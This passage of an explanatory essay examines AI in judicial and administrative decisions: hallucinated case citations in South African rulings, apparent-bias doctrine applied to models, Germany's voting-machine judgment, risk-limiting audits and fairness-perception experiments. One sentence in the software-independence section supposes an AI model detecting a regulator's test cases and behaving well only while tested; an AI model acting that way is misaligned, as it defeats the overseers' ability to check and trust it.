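Later the same month, judges in Johannesburg handled a similar problem more gently. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily) ordered that the children stay at their school while the father tried to appeal. Both sides agreed that this ruling contained 11 faulty references, including one to a nonexistent case called Lubbe v Volkswagon SA, but the errors had not come from the lawyers.

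All three appeal judges upheld the order, and two declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case. She did not find that anyone had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. She wrote that if she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Instead she treated the matter as an error, reconsidered the order under genuine authorities, and reached the same result. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

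Her comments on delegation are therefore not binding, but they are the clearest judicial support in these cases for letting outsiders check a decision. "An essential quality of law is its verifiability", she wrote, and a judgment should not come from a process in which "the genesis of the conclusion remains concealed or obscure". She also thought an invented precedent was worse in a judgment than in a lawyer's argument, because a judge has no opponent to catch it.

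South Africa's Labour Court had acted on weaker evidence that July. Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, reports that it halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees on prima facie evidence that the chairperson may have relied on legal authorities invented by AI. The order only paused the hearing until a court could review the chairperson's rulings. Still, of these cases it comes closest to the apparent-bias approach, in which a real possibility of bias is enough.

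In nearly every case where someone suspected that a chatbot had been used, bad work raised the suspicion. Schafler and colleagues suspect that nobody would have found out about the Quebec arbitrator's use of AI if it had invented nothing. As models make fewer such mistakes, losing parties will have fewer clues that someone delegated a decision to AI. They may have to rely on disclosures like McNall's, which depend on the honesty of the person making them.

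Parties who agree in advance to a machine's involvement have less reason to object to it later. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls a dispute from his legal training in 1999, when he wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator he was assisting. The losing company learned of this from the bill and alleged that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. The court added that an assistant must never take over the decision itself.

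The American Arbitration Association relies on consent in a similar way. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The software then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. Consent answers the complaint about delegation, but it doesn't make the draft accurate or unbiased. Consent also means little when people can't refuse, as with decisions about state benefits.

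### Does the apparent-bias rule fit a model?

Courts that wanted to give appearances more weight in AI cases would probably start with the apparent-bias tests, which cover interests, relationships and conduct. A model has no investments or relatives and makes no public statements outside the case, but the people behind it may. A developer may earn more when its model refuses claims, and a government department that uses a model to judge claims against itself has a stake in the outcome. The two-step test from Australia's Ebner case works well enough here. The first step is to identify what could distort the decision, in this case the developer's financial interest. The second is to explain how it could do so, in this case through the developer's control over the model's design.

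The tests work less well when nobody has a motive. Stolper writes that a model trained on old judgments can learn and amplify prejudices that are hard to spot in any single judgment, and that the experts who label its training examples can pass on their own views. These people may have no stake in the cases the model later handles.

The best evidence of such a bias would be the model's record of decisions. The law discourages that kind of evidence against human judges. Under the Locabail judgment, a judge's previous decisions would not ordinarily justify an objection. In France, a researcher used machine learning to compare judges' asylum decisions and found that certain judges had rejected most of the applications before them. France then made it a crime to profile individual judges in this way. There may be good reasons to protect judges from such statistics, but software should not get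 the same protection.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a broader, objective test under Article 6 of the European Convention, which protects the right to a fair trial. Under this test, doubts about a tribunal's impartiality can be legitimate even when the judge has no personal interest in the case. Stolper considers the test important because a litigant would find it even harder to prove bias inside a model than prejudice in a judge. On this view, using AI does not by itself make a court partial, but doubts could become legitimate if the parties did not know about the AI, if nobody independent had tested it, if judges lacked the training to question its output, or if judges had to justify every departure from it. In 2024, a Dutch court avoided the problem of undisclosed use by stating in its judgment that it had used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last.

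Stolper supports the case for disclosure with Kress v France (2001). In French administrative courts, an independent lawyer called the Government Commissioner gave an opinion on how the judges should decide. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the Commissioner argued in public for one result and then joined the judges' private deliberations, though without a vote, so the losing side could reasonably feel at a disadvantage. Stolper reads the ruling as condemning the parties' inability to comment on the Commissioner's opinion, but the court rejected that complaint because lawyers could ask for the gist of the opinion before the hearing and reply in writing afterwards.

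On this reading, Kress is closer to the Sussex case, in which the clerk withdrew with the justices. A judge who asks a model for its view of a case also takes advice in private. The parallel is imperfect because the model has not argued for either side in public. But parties who do not know that the judge consulted it cannot reply, and the French procedure survived the first complaint because it gave parties a chance to do so.

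The old test, reasonable apprehension of bias, can also apply to the person who works with the model. Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, suggests that it might be met when someone regularly and unreflectively accepts a system's recommendations. Courts know how to examine human conduct, but this would be tricky to prove. An official who approves 990 recommendations out of 1,000 may be accepting them without thought or may have a very good model, so the time spent on each one would be better evidence than the number approved.

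Scassa draws most of the article's lessons from R v R.D.S., the Canadian case about a black judge's remarks on how police officers treat non-white groups. Comparing the case to AI needs care, because apparent bias differs from discrimination. A judge who owns shares in a company may look biased without discriminating against anyone, and a model can discriminate even if nobody behind it has a stake in the result. In R.D.S. the two were hard to separate, because the judges who found an appearance of bias tended to treat the majority's experience as neutral and a black judge's experience as a departure from it. People observing an AI system may also treat the majority's experience as neutral. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, people will disagree about whether its arrest figures are plain facts or the product of bias, and collecting more figures will not settle the disagreement.

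R.D.S. also suggests that a rule about appearances can penalise candour. As Scassa notes, none of the reviewing judges would have found an appearance of bias if the trial judge had stopped after assessing the evidence. She was criticised for revealing more of her thinking. An agency that expects people to judge its model by appearances has the same reason to give bland explanations, and a list of the factors the model used may leave out the assumptions that matter most.

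Many proposals for AI oversight rely on a human to check the model's output, but Scassa observes that they seldom specify who the checker should be, how they should be appointed, or whether the people affected will learn their identity. The apparent-bias rule depends on such information. McCarthy could complain about the deputy clerk only because he found out who the man was and which firm he belonged to. Checkers would also have a personal reason to agree with the model if, as Scassa suggests might happen, an automated system monitored them and flagged frequent disagreement as an anomaly.

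### One model, many cases

If a judge looks biased, another judge would take over the case, but if a court finds that a model looks biased, there may be no other model to switch to. A single model may also handle every case of its kind, so a doubt about it extends to all of them, including those already closed. An appeal won't help much if the appeal body uses the same model.

The Houston scores had an extreme form of this problem because the formula compared teachers with one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The district told teachers that it could not fix a single score without rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable cost. The remedies in these cases were correspondingly broad. Wisconsin's court required warnings with COMPAS scores in all future sentencing reports, and Houston's settlement covered every teacher with an unverifiable score. Under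 India's rule, thousands of rulings might turn out to be no decisions at all if a tribunal used one faulty model throughout its work.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 judges were biased. Suppose instead that one model decides all 1,000 cases and has a 2% chance of being biased. The average number of biased decisions is still 20, but the judges would produce about 20 every time, whereas the model would produce either none or 1,000.

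If the model fails the test for apparent bias in that example, the chance that it is biased rises to about one in four, as it did for the judges who failed. Removing it will probably mean discarding a sound model and finding another way to decide 1,000 cases, but keeping it leaves a one-in-four chance that everyone gets a biased decision.

An investigator with access to a model can also test it by running the same case hundreds of times with only the claimant's surname changed, which nobody can do with a judge. The cost of the test is spread over all 1,000 cases. Suspicious circumstances are therefore a better reason to test a shared model than to remove it at once, though it may be worth pausing the model in the meantime where a wrong decision would do serious harm. If the owner refuses to allow a test, the one-in-four chance is the only evidence available, and the case for switching the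 model off becomes much stronger.

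## Must ordinary citizens be able to check a machine for themselves?

When an investigator tests a model, everyone else has to take the investigator's word for the result. People accept this for many products, but on 3 March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected it for voting machines, ruling that ordinary citizens must be able to check the count themselves (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009). This requirement goes further than the apparent-bias rule, which an official can satisfy by having no suspicious ties.

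### The voting machines of 2005

About two million people in five German states voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. A voter pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper. The machine stored each vote in an electronic memory, added up the votes at the end of the day and printed the totals. Officials could check that the number of votes matched the number of voters, but this would not reveal whether the machine had moved a vote from one party to another. They could also print the stored votes and count them by hand, but the printouts came from the same memory that needed checking.

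Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved the design. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Two voters challenged the election. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that in tests on a similar Dutch model, a person with brief training could swap the chip holding the software in under five minutes. The ministry replied that no way of voting is perfectly secure and that public scrutiny was one safeguard among several.

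The court found the use of the machines unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge", and nobody could do that with these machines. It did not decide whether the machines were secure enough or met the technical regulations.

It derived this rule from the constitution's commitments to democracy, republican government and the rule of law. In a democracy the state's authority comes from elections, so people must be able to rule out or correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. In a republic elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so checking them is also a task for citizens. The rule of law requires the state to use its power openly, so that people can see what officials do.

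The court wanted voters to have "well-founded trust", which is close to O'Neill's idea of intelligently placed trust. A survey showing that voters liked the machines would not have helped the ministry.

### Why expert approval was not enough

The institute had tested samples long before election day, so even a voter who fully trusted its engineers couldn't tell what the machine in her polling station had done with her vote. Seals, guarded storage and criminal penalties make manipulation less likely, but citizens must still rely on the officials who apply them. The court held that even all these measures together could not make up for citizens' inability to check the machines for themselves.

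It also found that publishing the test reports and the source code would not be enough, because only specialists can evaluate them. This counts against equating transparency with publishing code, and the same objection would apply at least as strongly to a secret AI model certified by an expert.

The court also reasoned that one fault in a program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The ministry had argued that any manipulation would stay local because local authorities stored the machines and counted the votes separately. This is a fair answer to the worry that an intruder might replace a chip, but it doesn't address a fault that the manufacturer has put into every copy of the software.

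### What a paper record adds

The court allowed voting machines only if each vote was also recorded outside the machine's electronic memory, in a form that the voter could check. A machine could print each vote for the voter to approve and officials to keep for a recount, or a scanner could count ballots that voters had marked on paper. Anyone who doubted the software could then count the paper. The court left open whether other technical means could serve the same purpose, so cryptographic proofs might be acceptable.

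The court allowed exceptions only to protect other constitutional interests. Nobody can watch a postal voter fill in a ballot at home, but postal voting lets more people take part, which the constitution also protects. The arguments for the Nedap machines did not meet this standard. Machines that keep a paper record can also prevent counting errors. The secrecy of the ballot does not stop a voter from checking her own vote. The constitution doesn't guarantee a quick result, and German officials usually had a preliminary one within hours anyway.

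The court let the 2005 result stand, so its ruling mattered more for later elections. It saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them, and considered any effect on the distribution of seats marginal at most. It gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place, and noted that the breach was unintentional and the law had been unclear. One of the complainants had already pointed out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that a machine nobody can check also destroys the evidence needed to prove manipulation. But the parliament had been sitting for more than three years, and removing it would have been far more disruptive than giving McCarthy a new hearing with a different clerk.

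In Bremen, voters mark paper ballots and counting teams type them into a program whose source code even the election officials do not have. A voter challenged this after the May 2023 state election, but the state's constitutional court, the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen (2024), upheld the count. The court accepted that counting software increases the risk of manipulation and that officials must therefore provide extra safeguards and openness to the public. It found that they had done this by taking precautions before the election and releasing a file of all the ballots afterwards.

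The voter had compared that file by hand with the official result and found discrepancies. The returning officer traced them to a fault in passing data from one program to another. The final result had left out 354 valid votes from five districts, though this changed no seats. A test count before the election had shown no apparent errors. So an outsider without access to the code found a mistake that certification and testing had missed. That is good evidence for the German rule, even though he lost his case. But his check was limited. He said he needed each ballot's district number to compare samples of the file with the paper ballots, and the court refused to give him those numbers because they could identify voters.

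### Software independence

Computer scientists in the United States had reached a similar position on engineering grounds. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot change the election result undetectably. In a later paper with the same title, Rivest (2008) proposes a test: a system depends on its software if an adversary who secretly replaced all of it could change the winner without leaving evidence. A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records fails this test. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because a hand count could expose the fraud. The ballots would also let officials correct the result without rerunning the election, a further property that Rivest calls strong software independence.

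His advice is to "verify the election results, not the voting system". Malicious code might detect a test of the system and work correctly until the test ends, as an AI model might if it could detect a regulator's test cases. Officials can confirm that a machine runs the certified program, but that program may contain errors, and Rivest considered it effectively impossible to find every error in complex software on an election budget. Proofs that software is correct may have become cheaper since 2008, but officials would still need to show that the machine was running the proven program.

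Software independence is less demanding than the German rule in one respect, because it does not require that people without expertise be able to detect errors. Rivest counts an error as detectable if a voter, an official, an auditor or anyone else except the adversary could detect it.

Neither approach works well if voters don't read what the machine prints. Rivest assumes that enough of them will check it. But according to *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, voters evidently do not verify most of the output of ballot-marking devices, which fill in a paper ballot for the voter. If a voter does notice an error, officials cannot tell whether she or the machine made it. A later audit can therefore establish only what the paper says, which may differ from what voters chose. Ballots marked by hand avoid this problem, which is why the current voting system documented in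 VotingWorks' *Software Independence* relies on them. The German court required only that voters be able to check, so a machine might satisfy it even if everyone ignored the printouts.

### Confirming an election with 470 ballots

A paper record is of little use if nobody compares it with the reported result. Appel and Stark (2020) argue that officials should find the true winner and give voters convincing evidence that they have. Counting every ballot by hand would provide that evidence, and so can checking a random sample if the auditors choose its size properly.

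This is the purpose of a risk-limiting audit. Its risk limit is the greatest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit. With a limit of 10%, if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. (This is different from saying that a result which passes has a 10% chance of being wrong.)

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a version called a ballot-polling audit, in which auditors draw ballots at random and read them by eye. They need no information from the machine except the reported result. Suppose officials report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, with no other candidates or invalid ballots. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice A's reported share) for each ballot for A, and by 0.9 (twice B's) for each ballot for B. If the score reaches 10,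 which is 1 divided by the 10% risk limit, they stop and confirm the result. Otherwise they keep drawing, and may end up counting every ballot by hand.

To see why this works, suppose the election was really a tie. Each new ballot is then equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so on average the score does not grow. A positive score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If B really won, the chance is even smaller.

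Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, reproduce the formula for the average number of ballots needed when the reported result is accurate. With two candidates it reduces to

average sample ≈ [ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2w)] ÷ [w ln(2w) + l ln(2l)]

where α is the risk limit, w and l are the reported shares of the winner and the loser, and ln is the natural logarithm. For this election, the top line is 2.3026 + 0.0477 = 2.3503 and the bottom line is 0.05242 − 0.04741 = 0.00501, which gives about 470 ballots. As a check, a sample of 469 ballots with 258 for A and 211 for B produces a score of about 10.6, just above the stopping point.

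Half of these audits would finish within about 330 ballots, but one in ten would need more than about 970. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) calculates that lowering the risk limit to 5% raises the average to about 600 ballots.

The number of ballots an audit needs to check barely depends on the size of a large electorate, so 470 would be enough for a city or a country. It depends far more on the margin, averaging about 120 at 60–40 and about 46,000 at 50.5–49.5. Inaccurate totals can also add a lot of work. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a result reported as 70–30 when the true split was 60–40. A BRAVO audit would probably end in a full recount, even though the reported winner was correct.

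Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected audit sample was 307 ballots across 255 state-level US presidential contests between 1992 and 2008. Real audits can be much larger. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, although Stark (2023) estimates that a newer method would have needed only about 1,300.

An ordinary citizen can follow most of a ballot-polling audit. She can watch the auditors draw the ballots, read them herself and update the score on a calculator. But she needs some probability theory, or has to trust someone who knows it, to understand why the auditors may stop when the score reaches 10. A full hand count requires no theory, so it satisfies the German rule more clearly than a sample does.

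### Medicines, aircraft and speed cameras

People board aircraft and take medicines without being able to check either, and few object to relying on experts' certificates, partly because failures tend to show. A badly designed aircraft crashes even if experts have certified it. Drug trials compare patients who took the medicine with patients who did not, so a regulator can learn whether it works without fully understanding how. Crashes and trial results are evidence from outside the product, much as paper ballots are evidence from outside the voting machine. Some harms take years to appear, but a miscounted vote may never be noticed.

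Regulators also have little to gain from approving an aircraft that crashes, whereas a government that approves voting machines is usually competing in the election. The German court did not make this argument, but it helps explain why a certificate might reassure a passenger but not an opposition voter.

Speed cameras are a closer comparison, because the institute that tested the Nedap machines also approves them. A driver in Lower Saxony was fined €105 for driving 22 km/h over the limit. He complained that the camera had not stored its raw measurements, so no expert could recheck his speed. The appeal court in Braunschweig held that the institute's approval and a valid calibration were enough, and that no rule required officials to keep the data needed to reconstruct the measurement.

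The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) declined to take up his constitutional complaint because he had not argued it fully enough, so it did not settle the point. Saarland's constitutional court had sided with a driver on the same issue in 2019. The complainant's lawyer told the federal court that later tests had found errors in this type of camera, and that experts could have noticed them sooner from raw data. If that is right, the case shows that relying on approval alone can let errors go unnoticed for longer. Even so, approval was enough to uphold a fine, although it had not been enough to justify a vote count that could not be verified.

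### What carries over to AI

An AI model that decides benefit claims resembles the voting machine in some ways. Its mistakes can stay hidden, since a claimant who is wrongly refused may assume the decision was correct. One fault can affect every case, and the agency that approves the model may save money when the model refuses people.

The court's constitutional reasons apply less well to AI systems. A benefits decision uses state power, so the rule-of-law argument applies to it. But unlike an election, it does not give the state its authority, and citizens do not make it together. A private bank's credit model resembles an election even less. The judgment is therefore a weak basis for demanding that ordinary people be able to check every AI system.

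Checking the result rather than the machine is more useful, but it requires independent evidence of the right answer. A vote count has a correct total, which people can establish by recounting the ballots. Some automated decisions can be checked in a similar way. If the law sets a benefit by a published formula, the agency can send the claimant the formula and the figures it used, and she can redo the calculation without knowing anything about the software. The Houston teachers could not do this, since even their expert could not reproduce their scores.

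Other decisions have a right answer that emerges late or never. If a prisoner stays in prison because a model rates him as dangerous, nobody finds out what he would have done outside. Judgements such as how severely an illness limits someone's daily life may have no single correct answer, and competent assessors can disagree about them.

An agency could still borrow the sampling method by drawing closed cases at random and asking independent assessors to decide them again without seeing the model's answer. If they found no errors in 230 cases, the agency could rule out an error rate of 1% or more with the same 10% risk limit. But the assessors can make mistakes too, and where the law calls for judgement, the check would measure agreement more than correctness.

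A low error rate also protects claimants less than it protects candidates. An election audit only has to confirm who won, so it can tolerate small miscounts. Bremen's 354 missing votes changed no seats, but the same number of wrongful refusals would each leave someone without money they were owed. At an error rate just under 1%, a model that decided 100,000 claims could get nearly 1,000 of them wrong, so claimants would still need a way to challenge individual decisions.

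Privacy also makes public checking harder. Officials can show anonymous ballots to anyone who wants to watch a count, but a benefits file may contain medical records and bank statements. The agency could let a claimant see her own file and let independent assessors see a sample, but other citizens would have to trust the assessors.

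## What makes an AI decision seem fair to the public?

Most people never check an official decision about them, even when they could. They judge its fairness from what they can see, such as who decided, whether anyone listened and what the decision letter said. Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of its result. They have studied people's perceptions of it since the 1970s, and more recently they have run experiments on how people perceive it when software makes the decision or helps a person make it.

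### Do fair procedures make people obey?

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey authorities partly because they think the authorities' procedures are fair, not just because they fear punishment. Someone who thinks a court treated her fairly is more likely to believe it has the right to decide, and so to accept its ruling even if she loses. In his theory, a procedure seems fair mainly when people can give their side, the decision-maker is neutral and gives reasons, and officials treat people with respect.

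Psychologists disagree about why having a say matters. One view, described in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), is that people want to influence the result. But people may rate a process as fairer because they could speak, even if their words had little effect. Tyler and others think this is because being heard shows people that they count as members of the community. Software can take account of what a claimant says, so it could satisfy a wish for influence, but it is less clear that it can recognize anyone as a member of the community.

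Tyler's best-known evidence comes from interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, about 800 of whom he interviewed again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking the law less often. However, someone who already respects authority may both remember being treated fairly and keep the law, without one causing the other. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found that surveys consistently link perceived fair treatment to perceived legitimacy, and nearly always link legitimacy to compliance. But they concluded that nobody had established whether changing procedures would change how people behave.

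Tyler's theory is therefore well supported as an account of which beliefs go together, but less so as a prediction of what a court gains by improving its procedures. Experiments on AI avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning the procedure each participant reads about, so if ratings differ between the groups, the procedure caused the difference. But participants only give opinions about a story, so the experiments don't test whether they would obey the decision.

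### The human–AI fairness gap

In September 2020, Chen and his co-authors gave 1,710 Americans, a sample matched to the national population, a story about a man who wanted either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the researchers also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. The story described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

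Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58. That is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), so many people who read about the algorithm gave higher ratings than some people who read about the judge. The type of case mattered more, as participants rated bail and sentencing decisions more than a point higher than the camera arbitration, whether a human or an algorithm made them.

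In the version with an algorithm and a hearing, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and easily understood reasoning raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference in either effect between the human judge and the algorithm. Together, these improvements were about as large as the fairness gap between the two, so an algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

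The comparison favors the algorithm, since a human judge could also hold a hearing and give clear reasons, and the gap in perceived fairness would then return. Offsetting the gap is more relevant where the realistic alternative is an official with too many cases to hear anyone or explain much, as may be true of many benefits decisions.

To find out why people preferred the human, the researchers also asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel able to make his arguments. They attributed 29% of the gap to perceived accuracy and 27% to thoroughness, but only 12% to understanding and 2% to having a say. If that is right, much of the gap could close as people learn that a system is accurate. However, participants rated fairness first, so those who disliked the algorithm may have marked it down on the other questions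 too. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis depends on a strong assumption they could not verify.

### What reasons add

The claimant in the invented benefits case received a decision and a telephone number. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how much difference a better letter would make. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who had applied for a master's course. Some letters had a human signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

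The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the mother received one of the following:

- no reasons
- a statement that the authority allocated places under the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for allocating places
- the criteria, plus the fact that the centres she had chosen were full
- the criteria, plus the advice that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away

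Without reasons, automated decisions scored almost 0.6 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale. When the letter gave reasons specific to the case, the gap shrank to about 0.2. Specific reasons raised the ratings of human decisions by 0.7 to 0.8 points and those of automated decisions by 1.1 to 1.2. An automated decision with specific reasons therefore scored at least half a point higher than a human decision with none. It made little difference overall whether the letter explained the actual cause or what would have changed the result.

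The gap nearly disappeared for university admission, but some of it remained in the daycare case. The sentence about applicable regulations also raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it contained no information about the decision. An agency that only wanted to look fairer could therefore get part of the benefit by adding a sentence like this.

Chen and colleagues had found that understandable reasoning helped humans and algorithms about equally, so it did not narrow the gap between them. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues only told participants that the reasoning was easy to follow, whereas the German participants read the reasons themselves. A specific reason shows people that the system considered the individual case, which they may more readily assume a human official has done. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differed in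 country and type of decision.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable ruling that a court had made with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

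People who received an explanation were also less inclined to appeal. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 after an explanation of its recommendation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Tyler's question of whether people accept decisions that go against them. However, participants still leaned towards appealing, and their trust had risen only to around the middle of the scale. Fewer appeals are desirable only if the rulings are correct. The reported figures all concern AI-assisted rulings, so they do not show whether an AI-assisted ruling with an explanation would seem as fair as a ruling by a judge working alone.

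The Dublin researchers found that a feeling of respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Chen's team found that accuracy and thoroughness matter more than feeling heard or understood, but they were studying why people prefer humans, not why explanations help, so the two findings need not conflict. Someone may doubt a machine because she expects it to make mistakes, and still feel that a court respects her when it explains what the machine did.

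### How much human involvement is enough?

Few agencies plan to hand important decisions entirely to software. Usually an official is supposed to use or approve its output, but how much the official does varies a good deal. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) had 1,598 people in the United States each read about one of four arrangements in three settings: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where to settle refugees. Participants rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any individual case.

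| Arrangement | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human uses the computer's assessment and always makes a separate one | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human usually relies on the computer's assessment alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated decisions fairest when a human always analysed the case and also had the computer's assessment. They rated decisions by the computer alone lowest, but still above the middle of the scale, and the highest and lowest ratings were little more than half a point apart. The sample was also unusual. Participants came from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nearly two-thirds were men, and most had a degree.

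More surprisingly, participants rated an official who usually relied on the computer about as fair as one who worked without it. In practice, this arrangement may differ little from full automation, since the official analyses only some of the cases. Scassa worried about officials who regularly accept a system's recommendations without reflection. The public may be less worried than she is, or may think the official is more independent than the description suggests.

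People saw the combination of human and computer as fairer partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Accuracy did not explain why they disliked the computer deciding alone, because they thought it about as accurate as the human. In the American bail experiment, though, lower perceived accuracy seemed to explain a good part of the gap. These results suggest that proving a system accurate would answer some people's objection to full automation but not others'.

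More recent evidence also suggests that people object mainly to full automation. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate the same kind of legal decision, described as coming from an AI, a human or both. The AI judge scored significantly lower for the fairness of its procedure and for how it treated people, while the combination scored about the same as the human. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the combination and the human. If the three groups were equal in size, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the human–AI gap in the bail experiment.

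A larger British experiment looked at a more routine task, taking notes. In a 2026 article, Meers, Leishman and Salter reported how 1,127 carers in England reacted to software that does this for social workers. As Meers describes the design, some carers read about a social worker who took notes in the usual way, some about one who used an AI tool called Magic Notes and checked its summary, and others about one who used the summary unchecked.

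*Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, reports that the carers rated unchecked AI notes lower on every aspect of procedural fairness but trusted checked notes about as much as the social worker's own. Average ratings can hide wide disagreement. Meers and colleagues sorted the carers' attitudes into four types, from "enthusiasts" to "resistant", so an agency could reassure most people and still face firm opposition from the rest.

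### Two studies of AI as a judge's assistant

The largest British study of whether people accept judges using AI for routine work found strong objections, even though a human remains in charge. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues published it in 2025 as *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI and public law. They ran two experiments about the part of the UK's First-tier Tribunal that hears benefit appeals. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to read about either the tribunal's usual process or one that used AI. The researchers used quotas to make the samples representative of the UK.

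One experiment, with 1,186 people, concerned an AI that summarised the papers for a case. Sargeant reports that 57.9% agreed that the usual process ensured fairness, compared with 21.7% for the process with the AI. The share who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 33.3% to 7.5%. The other experiment, with 1,242 people, concerned an AI that recorded and summarised the hearing. Agreement that the process was fair fell from 23.3% to 14.5%.

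The usual tribunal process, without AI, scored 57.9% for fairness in one experiment and 23.3% in the other. The vignettes may have described different parts of the process, or the lower figures may count only strong agreement. Either way, the sizes of the falls in ratings with AI are not directly comparable between the experiments. However, AI lowered ratings on every measure in both, including dignity, privacy and transparency. In their comments, participants often called the tools shortcuts that did not belong in a judge's work, and some suspected that the government could use them for manipulation.

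In Kenya, people had no such objection. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, which Brian Flanagan and colleagues published in 2025, describes an experiment with 2,246 people, representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each participant read four short cases. In one, a rule bans motorcycle taxis from shopping malls to prevent injuries to shoppers, and a man rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, relying on legal research by either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". Participants said how far they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate.

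The researchers predicted that it would make no difference whether a human or an AI clerk did the research, and *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports that decisions seemed no less legitimate with the AI clerk. Those decisions also scored above the middle of the scale. The experiment had enough participants that it should have detected even a fairly small loss of legitimacy.

The Kenyan and British results may differ partly because the experiments asked people to compare different things. In Kenya, participants compared a judge who relied on software for research with one who relied on a human assistant. In Britain, the alternative to AI was the tribunal's usual process, so participants may have been objecting to a judge who reads a summary instead of the papers, and might have disliked a human clerk's summary as well. An experiment that included such a clerk would show how much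 of the British reaction was about AI. National circumstances may also matter. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, so Kenyans may compare AI with a long wait rather than with a careful judge.

The wording may have mattered too, since "a special computer program" sounds less novel than AI and could bring to mind the legal databases that lawyers have used for decades. Finding the law is also a different job from summarising the evidence about someone's life, and a claimant who wants a judge to read her medical history may not care how the judge looks up a regulation.

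In many of the results, people accept AI when it adds to the attention a human gives their case and object when it replaces that attention. The best-rated arrangement in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study added a computer's assessment to a full human one. The carers accepted notes that a social worker had checked, whereas the tribunal's summaries looked like a way of reading less. The pattern has exceptions. Americans did not rate officials lower for usually relying on the computer. In a US survey of 1,800 people that Sargeant describes, respondents also preferred judges who used no AI to judges who used it as a supplement, though they liked judges who relied on it entirely much less than either.

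### Appeals, notices and the wrong information

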